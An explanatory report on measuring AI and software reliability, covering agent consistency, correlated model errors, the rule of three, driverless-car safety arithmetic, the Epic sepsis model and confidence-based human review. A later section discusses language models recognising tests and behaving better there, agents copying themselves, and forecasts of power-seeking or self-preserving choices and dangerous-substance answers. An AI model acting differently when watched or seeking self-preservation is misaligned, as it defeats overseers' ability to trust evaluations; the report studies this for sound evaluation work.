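| Agent and benchmark | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Chance that a retry succeeds after a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 34% |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 26% |
| Most accurate agent, GAIA | 79.2% | 0.84 | 24% |
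| Least accurate agent, GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 6% |

For each of the 15 agents on GAIA, at least about two-thirds of failures would have happened again on a second attempt. GPT-5.5 had the lowest share of these repeat failures. Retrying is still worthwhile when attempts are cheap and someone can tell that the first one failed.

The conversion has some limits. Rabanser and colleagues set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where they could, so results might vary more at ordinary settings. The score also records only success or failure, so an agent that gives five different wrong answers counts as perfectly consistent, even though the disagreement would warn a user. The three different dissertation titles from the chatbot that OpenAI tested were such a warning. And if a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a competent agent will be marked as failing that task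 every time.

The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the other 24 were faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists the faults, which include wrong passenger details in the answer key and answers that break the airline's own policy. Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy considerably, but each remaining task now accounts for almost 4% of the score.

Even when agents reached the same outcome, they got there in different ways. They tended to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more.

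### Rewording, confidence and broken rules

Repeating the same request shows only part of the variation a deployer will see, because customers word the same request differently. The researchers had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, then divided each agent's accuracy on the rewordings by its accuracy on the originals. On GAIA, this ratio ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. One agent had a ratio of 0.77, meaning its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when only the wording changed. GPT-5.5's ratio was 0.91 on GAIA and 1.00 on τ-bench. The researchers were surprised that most agents handled broken tools better than new wording.

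An error that looks consistent across five identical runs may disappear when a customer words the request differently, and so may a success. A deployer that wants to know how a model will behave in use should reword the request in some of its repeated runs.

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has not improved reliably, and on GAIA it has worsened for some of them. The most accurate agent on GAIA had the lowest discrimination, with an AUC of 0.57, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying the tasks it had got wrong.

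Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. GPT-5.5 followed every rule in 93.6% of cases. When it broke one, the average severity was 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The most common violation across all models was charging or refunding the wrong amount. A language model judged the violations and may have made mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy over 24 months of releases. They used two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, so an agent in a different product could score quite differently. Agents had also been able to find GAIA's answers in a file or online, according to the tracker, but the researchers closed these loopholes for the final version.

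### Errors that different systems share

If one model keeps making the same mistake, a deployer might ask a different model instead. This works only if the second model fails on different cases, and engineers have known for decades that developing systems separately does not guarantee this.

In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment with 27 programs that students at two American universities had written separately from the same specification. The programs were for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million test inputs. The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But eight programs failed together on two inputs, and two or more failed together on 1,255, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced.

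Some of the students had made equivalent logical mistakes without copying from each other. Knight and Leveson suggested that certain parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places. A vote among three of these programs would still have helped on average, but much less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 of them. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Larger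 and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

This makes a vote between models less useful, because agreement between strong models is weaker evidence of a right answer than it seems. Suppose three models each get 10% of four-option questions wrong, and their failures are independent. If they pick their wrong answers at random, at least two agree on the same wrong answer about 1% of the time. If any two wrong answers match 60% of the time, that rises to about 1.7%. The figure will be higher if the models also tend to fail on the same questions, as the 14 fast systems did in the 141 situations that Li and colleagues found.

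### How many runs a deployer needs

Finding out whether retries and votes would help is cheap. A deployer first runs the model once on, say, 1,000 cases with known answers. If it gets 100 wrong, the deployer reruns only those 100, twice each. Let *e* be the original error rate, *a* the share of reruns that fail and *b* the share of the 100 cases on which both reruns fail. The error rate of a majority vote of three would be about

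*e*(3*a* − 2*b*).

If 60% of the reruns fail and both fail on 50 of the cases, the vote would lower the error rate from 10% to only 8%. That estimate takes 1,200 runs instead of the 3,000 needed to run every case three times. (The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that each is simply right or wrong.)

Showing that a model is reliable on one particular case takes far more runs, because an occasional failure may not appear in the first few:

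| How often the model fails on the case | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
| --- | --- |
| Always | 1 |
| Half the time | 5 |
| 10% of the time | 29 |
| 1% of the time | 299 |

The 30 runs that Hägele and colleagues used are enough to notice a 10% failure rate on a single question, whereas five runs give only a 41% chance of noticing it. Hundreds of runs may be justified for a few fixed cases where a mistake would do serious harm, such as an instruction to delete a customer's records, but not for every case a model might be given.

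Consistent errors are easier to test for than random ones because a single run can reveal them, but only if the test includes a case that triggers them. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request that makes up 0.1% of the work. With 3,000 runs, a deployer has a 95% chance of finding the failure by testing 3,000 different requests once each, but less than a 10% chance by testing 100 requests 30 times each. Most runs should therefore go to new cases, with enough held back to rerun the ones that fail.

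## How much can testing show without an explanation?

A model that handles 3,000 test requests without a failure may still fail in use, but testers can be 95% confident that it will fail less than about once in 1,000 requests, even if they don't know how it works. That rate is low enough for many office jobs but far too high where one failure could kill. The estimate holds only if the tests resemble the real work.

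### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of cases, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that *n* tests all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

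*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes every test, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on its failure rate, which is 3 divided by the number of tests. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%, because a model with a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once. If the tests turn up one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two failures it becomes 6.3.

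This bound covers all the cases together. For any slice, only the tests that fall inside it count:

| Slice's share of cases | Expected tests out of 3,000 | Upper bound on the slice's failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 300 | 1% |
| 1% | 30 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 63% |

(The last row uses the exact formula, since the rule of three is too rough for three tests.)

A deployer who suspects a particular slice can learn much more about it from the same number of tests. If 1,500 of the 3,000 tests go to a slice that makes up 1% of cases, the other 1,500 go to the rest, and no failures appear, the slice's failure rate is bounded at 0.2% instead of 10%. The bound on the overall rate only rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The deployer has to guess the error pattern but doesn't need to know its cause. Testing every slice this way takes many more tests, however. With a hundred slices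 of equal size, bounding each one at 0.1% takes 300,000.

Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests in a similar way, because random tests may rarely include the conditions that account for most of the risk. For example, testers can inject errors into the inputs or deliberately make an agent's tools fail. The failure rate under such stress differs from the rate in ordinary use, so a deployer still needs some random tests.

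Assuming that failures are independent is also a strong assumption. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which four companies' test cars in California left self-driving mode. The monthly counts for two companies varied about as much as independent events would, but the variance for the other two was two to three times as large. If a model's failures cluster to that degree, 3,000 tests may provide only as much evidence as 1,000 to 1,500 independent ones.

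### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers faced the limits of this arithmetic long before language models existed. Some safety-critical systems needed a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted their work on the subject. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets it takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would cut that to about 340 years.

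Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure rates required of life-critical software. They also examined two ways around the problem. Extrapolating from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix faults still needs too much testing. Running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates would require showing that the programs almost never fail together, which would take as long as testing a single program to the same standard.

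*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that requirements for ultrahigh dependability are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A system may therefore be reliable enough even if nobody can show it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way.

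The difficulty is easier to see by asking what a clean test predicts. Someone who begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees *n* successes, should give the next *m* cases a chance of

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

of all succeeding. For *m* equal to *n*, this is about 50%. A clean test of 3,000 requests therefore gives even odds that the next 3,000 will also be clean, and only a 3% chance that the next 100,000 will be.

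### 275 million miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this kind of calculation to driverless cars. Their figure for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe, it has to drive

3/0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

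Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) cite Kalra and Paddock's estimate that it would take about 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, and calculate that about 43 people would die over that distance. At the human rate, about 54 would die. With fewer miles, luck could easily account for the difference.

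The car also has to stay the same throughout testing. A developer that changes the software every few months has to decide how many of the earlier miles still count as evidence.

### What prior knowledge adds

The calculation so far leaves out what people know about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, which test results then update. In a Bayesian calculation, "95% confidence" means that the system has a 95% probability of being good enough, whereas in the rule of three it means that a system that wasn't good enough would have had less than a 5% chance of passing.

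A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can justify one. When tests find few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, doesn't require the assessor to specify a complete prior. The assessor states how confident they are that the system meets an engineering goal, and the method uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with that statement.

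Let θ be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε, and let *p* be the higher rate that testing has to rule out. If *n* tests are clean, the most pessimistic prior assumes that a system which meets the goal only just meets it, and that any other system is only just worse than *p*, where it is hardest to detect. The resulting confidence that the failure rate is at most *p* is

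θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

Zhao and colleagues work through a car whose makers aim for a death rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. To be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor needs this many miles without a death:

| Prior confidence that the car meets its goal | Miles needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
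| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The 10% and 90% rows are Zhao and colleagues' figures, and the others follow from the formula. At 50%, the required mileage is almost the same as Kalra and Paddock's. At 95%, the assessor needs no test, so a regulator should examine the argument for the prior as carefully as the mileage.

A death changes the result drastically. By the same method, an assessor who began with 90% confidence would need about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million if one person died during the test. A car that met the goal would hardly ever kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that this car does not meet it. (The size of the jump depends on how safe the best possible car could be. Zhao and colleagues allow for one death in a million billion miles. If no car could do better than the goal itself, the figure would be about 500 million.)

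### Where the prior can come from

An assessor can have a well-founded prior without understanding a model's failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the parts around the model, such as a simple subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop. Such a part need not use machine learning, so engineers can often verify it by conventional methods. The assessor can then base the prior on the fraction of similar parts, checked in the same way, that proved free of dangerous faults after long use.

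Suppose 18 out of 20 did. That suggests a prior confidence of 90%, but 20 is a small sample, so a cautious assessor might use the 95% lower bound of 72%. The requirement then rises from 69 million miles to 185 million.

The same reasoning can apply beyond cars. A hospital may have good evidence that its dose-range check will stop any tenfold overdose, whatever mistake the model makes. A chatbot that answers open-ended questions has no simple guard against every kind of false statement, so its deployer would struggle to justify a high prior and would gain more than the hospital from understanding the model's failures.

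An older version can also supply part of the prior. Pan and colleagues say that evidence expires when the model, its documents or its tools change. Zhao and colleagues let some of it carry over, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles the new version needs |
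| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A 1% doubt about whether a new version is at least as safe as the old one adds 19 million miles to the testing required. An assessor of language models could rarely justify claiming 99% confidence, since a newer model can be worse than an older one. OpenAI's o3, for example, made false statements about people at twice the rate of o1. A company that moves its cars to a new city should be similarly cautious, because it may believe that the roads there are no more dangerous without being certain.

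Prior evidence can also help determine how fast to expand a deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that ties each stage of a release to a conservative estimate of the chance of getting through the next period without a failure.

### Forecasting rare failures

A test normally records only whether the model failed. But a request that got a harmless answer in the test might get a harmful one once in every ten thousand attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of a harmful answer for each test query, then use the queries most likely to produce one to forecast failures in a much larger deployment.

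Their method works in four steps:

1. Find the probability *p* that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so the researchers can often calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce it.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and convert each into a score, −log(−log *p*).
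3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such queries are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. It implies that −log *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

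| Number of queries | −log₁₀ *p* for the worst query | Chance that this query produces a harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who ran 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failures. The rule of three would then bound the failure rate at 0.3%, which allows anywhere from zero to 300 failures in 100,000 queries. The forecast predicts that the worst query at that scale will be dangerous.

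Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the results of deployments that were often a hundred or more times larger, and compared their forecasts with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. These are the average errors, converted from logarithms into factors:

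| Forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Simpler method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst query's chance of producing the harmful answer | 50 times too high or low | 250 times |
| Share of queries that often produce a revealing keyword | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 20 times | 300 times |

A few very bad forecasts raise the average error to a factor of 50. For the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, the share was 86%. The method was too optimistic in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A developer can use forecasts like these to tell a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in a hundred, but not to set a precise failure budget.

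The researchers also tried a more realistic measure, drawing at least 100 answers to each query and counting how many contained a key piece of the instructions. For substances where no query in a sample of 100 had succeeded half the time, they predicted whether any query in the larger set would, and were right in 75% of cases. Measuring 10,000 queries this way took at least a million answers, which requires a lot of computation.

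The researchers then studied ordinary deployment instead of deliberate misuse. A model wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and the researchers forecast how likely the worst set was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points. They acknowledge that the model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

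These forecasts don't need an explanation of the model, but they assume that the worst queries in use will be more extreme examples of the kind already in the test. If a model fails on a phrase that appears in none of the test queries, the ten highest scores won't show it. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the mix of queries changes, and attackers change their queries on purpose. The largest deployment they simulated was small compared with the billions of requests that popular models handle.

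### The Epic sepsis model

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests resemble the real work. When they don't, even a large test can be badly misleading, as the Epic Sepsis Model shows. Epic Systems makes the patient records software used by more than half of American hospitals, and its model gives each patient a sepsis risk score that is updated regularly. Doctors need the warning early because prompt treatment saves lives.

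Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model flagged 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic defined sepsis differently from the Michigan team, not that its analysis was wrong. Epic relied partly on billing codes, which vary from hospital to hospital, and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a medical definition and left out alerts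 that came after a clinician had intervened.

Another Michigan study, of 77,000 adult patients, separated the predictions by when the model made them. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives these results:

| Predictions included | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

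The researchers suspect the model was picking up doctors' own suspicions from the tests and treatments they had ordered. A larger test of the whole stay would only have estimated the wrong number more precisely. The pneumonia network's mistake about asthma had a similar source, since in both cases the records showed the effects of doctors' decisions as well as the disease.

Measurement alone exposed the problem, but knowing that the model used antibiotics as an input would have shown the researchers where to look. They could have guessed before any test that it might do worse on patients who had not started treatment.

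Results also varied widely between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. Almost none of the variation between the results was due to chance, so a hospital could not rely on that average either.

### What happened to the tool

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits to four American health systems that had all done so. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians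 showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

This time the company's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones. But hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

The new version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. Epic suggests starting an evaluation at 25, which would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites. The model also gives no usable score in the first hour until a blood count arrives, so the researchers had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, which a hospital using the model could not do.

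Even on one set of patients, the result depends on what counts as a prediction. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues ran the new version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 visits to three Boston-area hospitals. They first took one score per visit, as most studies do. This was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole visit. They then judged the scores hour by hour, checking each time whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

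| | One score per visit | Hour by hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

The usual method uses the time when sepsis begins, which no doctor knows in advance. It also ignores false alarms earlier in the stay of a patient who later develops sepsis. Muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, lowered the hourly AUC to 0.53. Wong and colleagues' score-by-score figures were higher, 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window, perhaps because their hospitals had adjusted the model. A hospital should therefore test the alerts as its staff will receive them, including any muting.

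Such a test is practical. The Boston hospitals ran the model for eleven weeks without showing staff its scores. The 31,951 visits included 1,049 with sepsis, enough to measure the share of cases the model caught to within about 3 percentage points. The number of cases the model is supposed to find matters more than the total size of the test. With 1,000 visits, for example, the test would have included only about 33 sepsis cases, and the margin of error would have been about 17 points.

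### When a model recognises a test

A sepsis model has no way to tell a test from a hospital ward, but a language model may realise that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did without mentioning it. The rule of three shows how much this could matter if the model behaves better in tests than in use. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and never fails on those. Only the other *n*(1 − *r*) tests carry any information, so the upper bound on its failure rate in use becomes

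3/[*n*(1 − *r*)].

| Share of 3,000 tests the model recognises | Upper bound on its failure rate in use |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 100% | None |

This is the worst case, since recognising a test may not change what a model does. But a deployer cannot learn *r* by running more tests of the same kind, or rely on the model to say when it recognises a test. Jones and colleagues' forecasts have the same weakness, because a model that recognises the test queries may give harmful answers a lower probability than it would in use.

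Tests that closely resemble real work make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. For example, a hospital can have a model draft discharge letters from current patients' records without sending them, which gives the model few clues that this is a test. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past use and applying their forecasts to live traffic after release. These measures suit ordinary mistakes better than rare and dangerous behaviour. A developer who wants to know whether an agent would copy itself to another computer usually has to stage the opportunity, and a capable agent may find the staging suspicious.

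Evidence from inside the model is most useful here. A developer that can detect when the model recognises a test can estimate *r*, discard the affected results and calculate the bound from the rest. But if the detection tool misses half of the recognised tests, the bound will be too low. Customers of a closed model also have to ask the developer for the estimate of *r*.

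## Do confidence scores and human reviewers catch unpredictable errors?

Even after thorough testing, a model still makes some errors in cases nobody could have predicted. To catch these, many deployers have the model give a confidence score with each answer and have a person review the answers with low scores. The scores and the reviewers both catch some errors, but models often give wrong answers high scores, and reviewers often accept wrong answers that look well supported.

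### When to send a case to a person

Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), weighs the risk of an error against the price of checking. A deployer should send a case to a person when

(1 − *p*) × cost of an error > cost of a review,

where *p* is the probability that the model is right. Suppose an error costs 1,000 euros and a review costs 20. At 98% confidence the expected cost of an error is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 euros, the same as the review, so the model may act alone only above 98%.

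How confident a model must be to act without review depends on the stakes. Suppose that at the hospital whose model copies prescriptions, a pharmacist's check costs 15 euros, while an error costs 50 euros on a routine prescription and 20,000 on a critical one. Skipping the check is then cheaper only when the model's confidence is above 70% on routine prescriptions and above 99.925% on critical ones. By the rule of three, the hospital would need to see 4,000 critical prescriptions without an error, which is eight months' worth, to confirm that the model's answers are right that often.

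The score only has to put each case on the correct side of the rule's threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Poor calibration or poor discrimination can still put a case on the wrong side.

Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong, an error costs 1,000 euros, a review costs 20, and reviewers catch every error they see:

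| What the model reports | Cases reviewed | Errors that get through | Total cost (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% on every case | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 99% on 800 cases (8 wrong), 79% on 200 (42 wrong) | 200 | 8 | 12,000 |
| 99.9% on the same 800 cases, 99% on the same 200 | 0 | 50 | 50,000 |
| 100% on the 950 right answers, 0% on the 50 wrong ones | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |

The model in the top row is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish correct outputs from errors, so the deployer has to have every case reviewed. The overconfident model in the third row ranks cases exactly as well as the model in the second row, but its scores are so high that no cases go to review.

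Overconfidence of this kind is fairly easy to repair. A deployer who checks a sample of answers will find that those with "99%" confidence are right only 79% of the time, and can raise the threshold to 99.5%. If the scores are too high for some kinds of cases and too low for others, one threshold is not enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. No threshold can fix poor discrimination, because the right and wrong answers have the same scores.

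### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee even when the confidence scores are poor. Instead of a single answer, it produces a list of possible answers that will usually include the right one. Suppose an insurer's model sorts letters into ten categories, and the insurer wants the list to include the right category 98% of the time:

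1. The insurer collects 999 letters that the model has not trained on, and staff record the right category for each.
2. For each letter, a program notes the model's confidence in the right category.
3. The program takes the 20th lowest of these 999 figures as its cut-off.
4. For each new letter, the program lists every category in which the model's confidence is at least as high as the cut-off.

If new letters come from the same mix as the old ones, a new letter is equally likely to fall at any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. The list therefore leaves out the right category at most 20 times in 1,000. A model with poor scores still meets the guarantee, but its lists are longer. The insurer can let the model handle letters whose list has only one category and send the others to staff.

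Like an overall error rate, the guarantee applies only to the letters as a whole. Letters about transferred policies make up 5% of the total, so the list could leave out the right category for 40% of them and still meet the 98% target. The insurer can fix this for any group it knows about by repeating the procedure on that group alone, which takes at least 49 letters for a 98% guarantee.

To protect slices nobody has thought of, the insurer can require a much lower overall miss rate. An overall rate of 0.1% keeps the rate below 2% in any slice that makes up at least 5% of letters. The cut-off is then the lowest of the 999 figures, which may make the lists so long that staff end up sorting most of the letters.

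The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the letters that the model handles alone. If half of all letters have only one category on the list, and all the misses are among them, the model gets 4% of those letters wrong instead of 2%. If the mix of letters changes, the guarantee no longer holds at all.

### Does a language model's confidence separate right from wrong?

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) reviewed how well confidence signals separate right from wrong answers to factual questions. Published AUCs were mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, and calculated how many right answers it would have to withhold to lower that rate to 5%:

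| AUC of the confidence score | Right answers withheld |
| --- | --- |
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | about 28% |
| 0.95 or more | less than 5% |

The published figures come from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. Results for newer ones vary widely. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They scored the models by the average of

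(stated probability − result)²,

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. Guessing among four options and honestly reporting 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

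Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. A model with the same accuracy that reported 82.7% confidence on every answer would score 0.143, so Gemini's confidence did carry some information about individual answers. However, a quarter of the questions were about things no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Correctly reporting low confidence is much easier on those than on an ordinary question where the answer contains a subtle mistake.

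Confidence is less useful on harder material. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A deployer who uses one threshold for all cases will therefore tend to review too many easy cases and too few hard ones. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), which tested one narrow task, the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, −0.02 for GPT-5.6 Sol and −0.14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents' confidence can be just as uninformative. The most accurate agent on GAIA had an AUC of 0.57.

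A confidence score's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC, can also vary between groups of people. *Calibrated?* (2026) added patients' sexual orientation or religion to medical questions where neither mattered. Some of these additions lowered the AUC of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, by more than 3 points, while GPT-5.1's AUC rose. A hospital that relies on a confidence score should therefore check it separately for different groups of patients.

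A model's behavior can be a better warning of error than its stated confidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six companies' leading models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. The models had to find the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones, and had to answer even if they used up their search budget. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 88% of the time when it finished on its own, but only 44% when the budget ran out. Those forced answers made up a fifth of its total but 14 of its 26 errors.

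The difference was smaller for Claude Fable 5 (87% against 72%), and the other four models hardly ever ran out. Sánchez also warns that some of the study's conclusions depend on how its automatic grader marked the answers. Still, a deployer can record this kind of signal with almost no extra work.

On a separate chart-reading quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average stated confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 3% of the questions wrong and Gemini got 16% wrong. A confidence threshold that suits one model may therefore be useless for another.

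Reviewers have less to check when confidence scores are good at separating correct outputs from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work to reach 76% reliability, but only 29.6% of the other's.

### Learning when to override a model

Reviewers also form their own ideas about when a model fails. To study this, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a game in which players sorted objects on an assembly line with the help of an AI called Marvin. Players could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a button that always gave the right answer. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one lost 16, and the button earned nothing. By Chow's rule, players should have accepted only when Marvin was more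 than 80% likely to be right.

Players could not learn to judge the objects, so they could earn money only by learning which ones Marvin got wrong. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One player lost money on a small red circle and started overriding Marvin on those, then lost money on small blue ones. This player took about half the game to work out that colour was irrelevant.

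Players earned more when a single short rule described the errors than when it took two. They earned less when the objects had more visible features, since there were more possible patterns to consider. They could still learn the pattern if Marvin was right about some of the objects in it, as long as Marvin was never wrong about objects outside it. But when Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects in the pattern and 15% of the rest, only about half of the players chose the best action, and that share barely rose as the game went on.

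A likely reason is that a scattered error looks like the start of a new pattern. The payoffs probably also discouraged learning, because accepting Marvin's advice on objects outside the pattern now earned an average of only 1 cent instead of 4. The experiment may even overstate how well people learn, because the researchers left out the lowest-scoring quarter of players and the rest found out immediately whether Marvin had been right, which a doctor may never learn.

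What people learn about a model is useful only while its error pattern stays the same. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) describes a doctor whose model predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model with one that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

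Suppose each model handles 1,000 patients. The old one makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and the doctor checks those cases and corrects every error. The new one makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, and the doctor accepts them. Although the new model makes fewer errors, 20 of them now affect patients, up from none with the old model.

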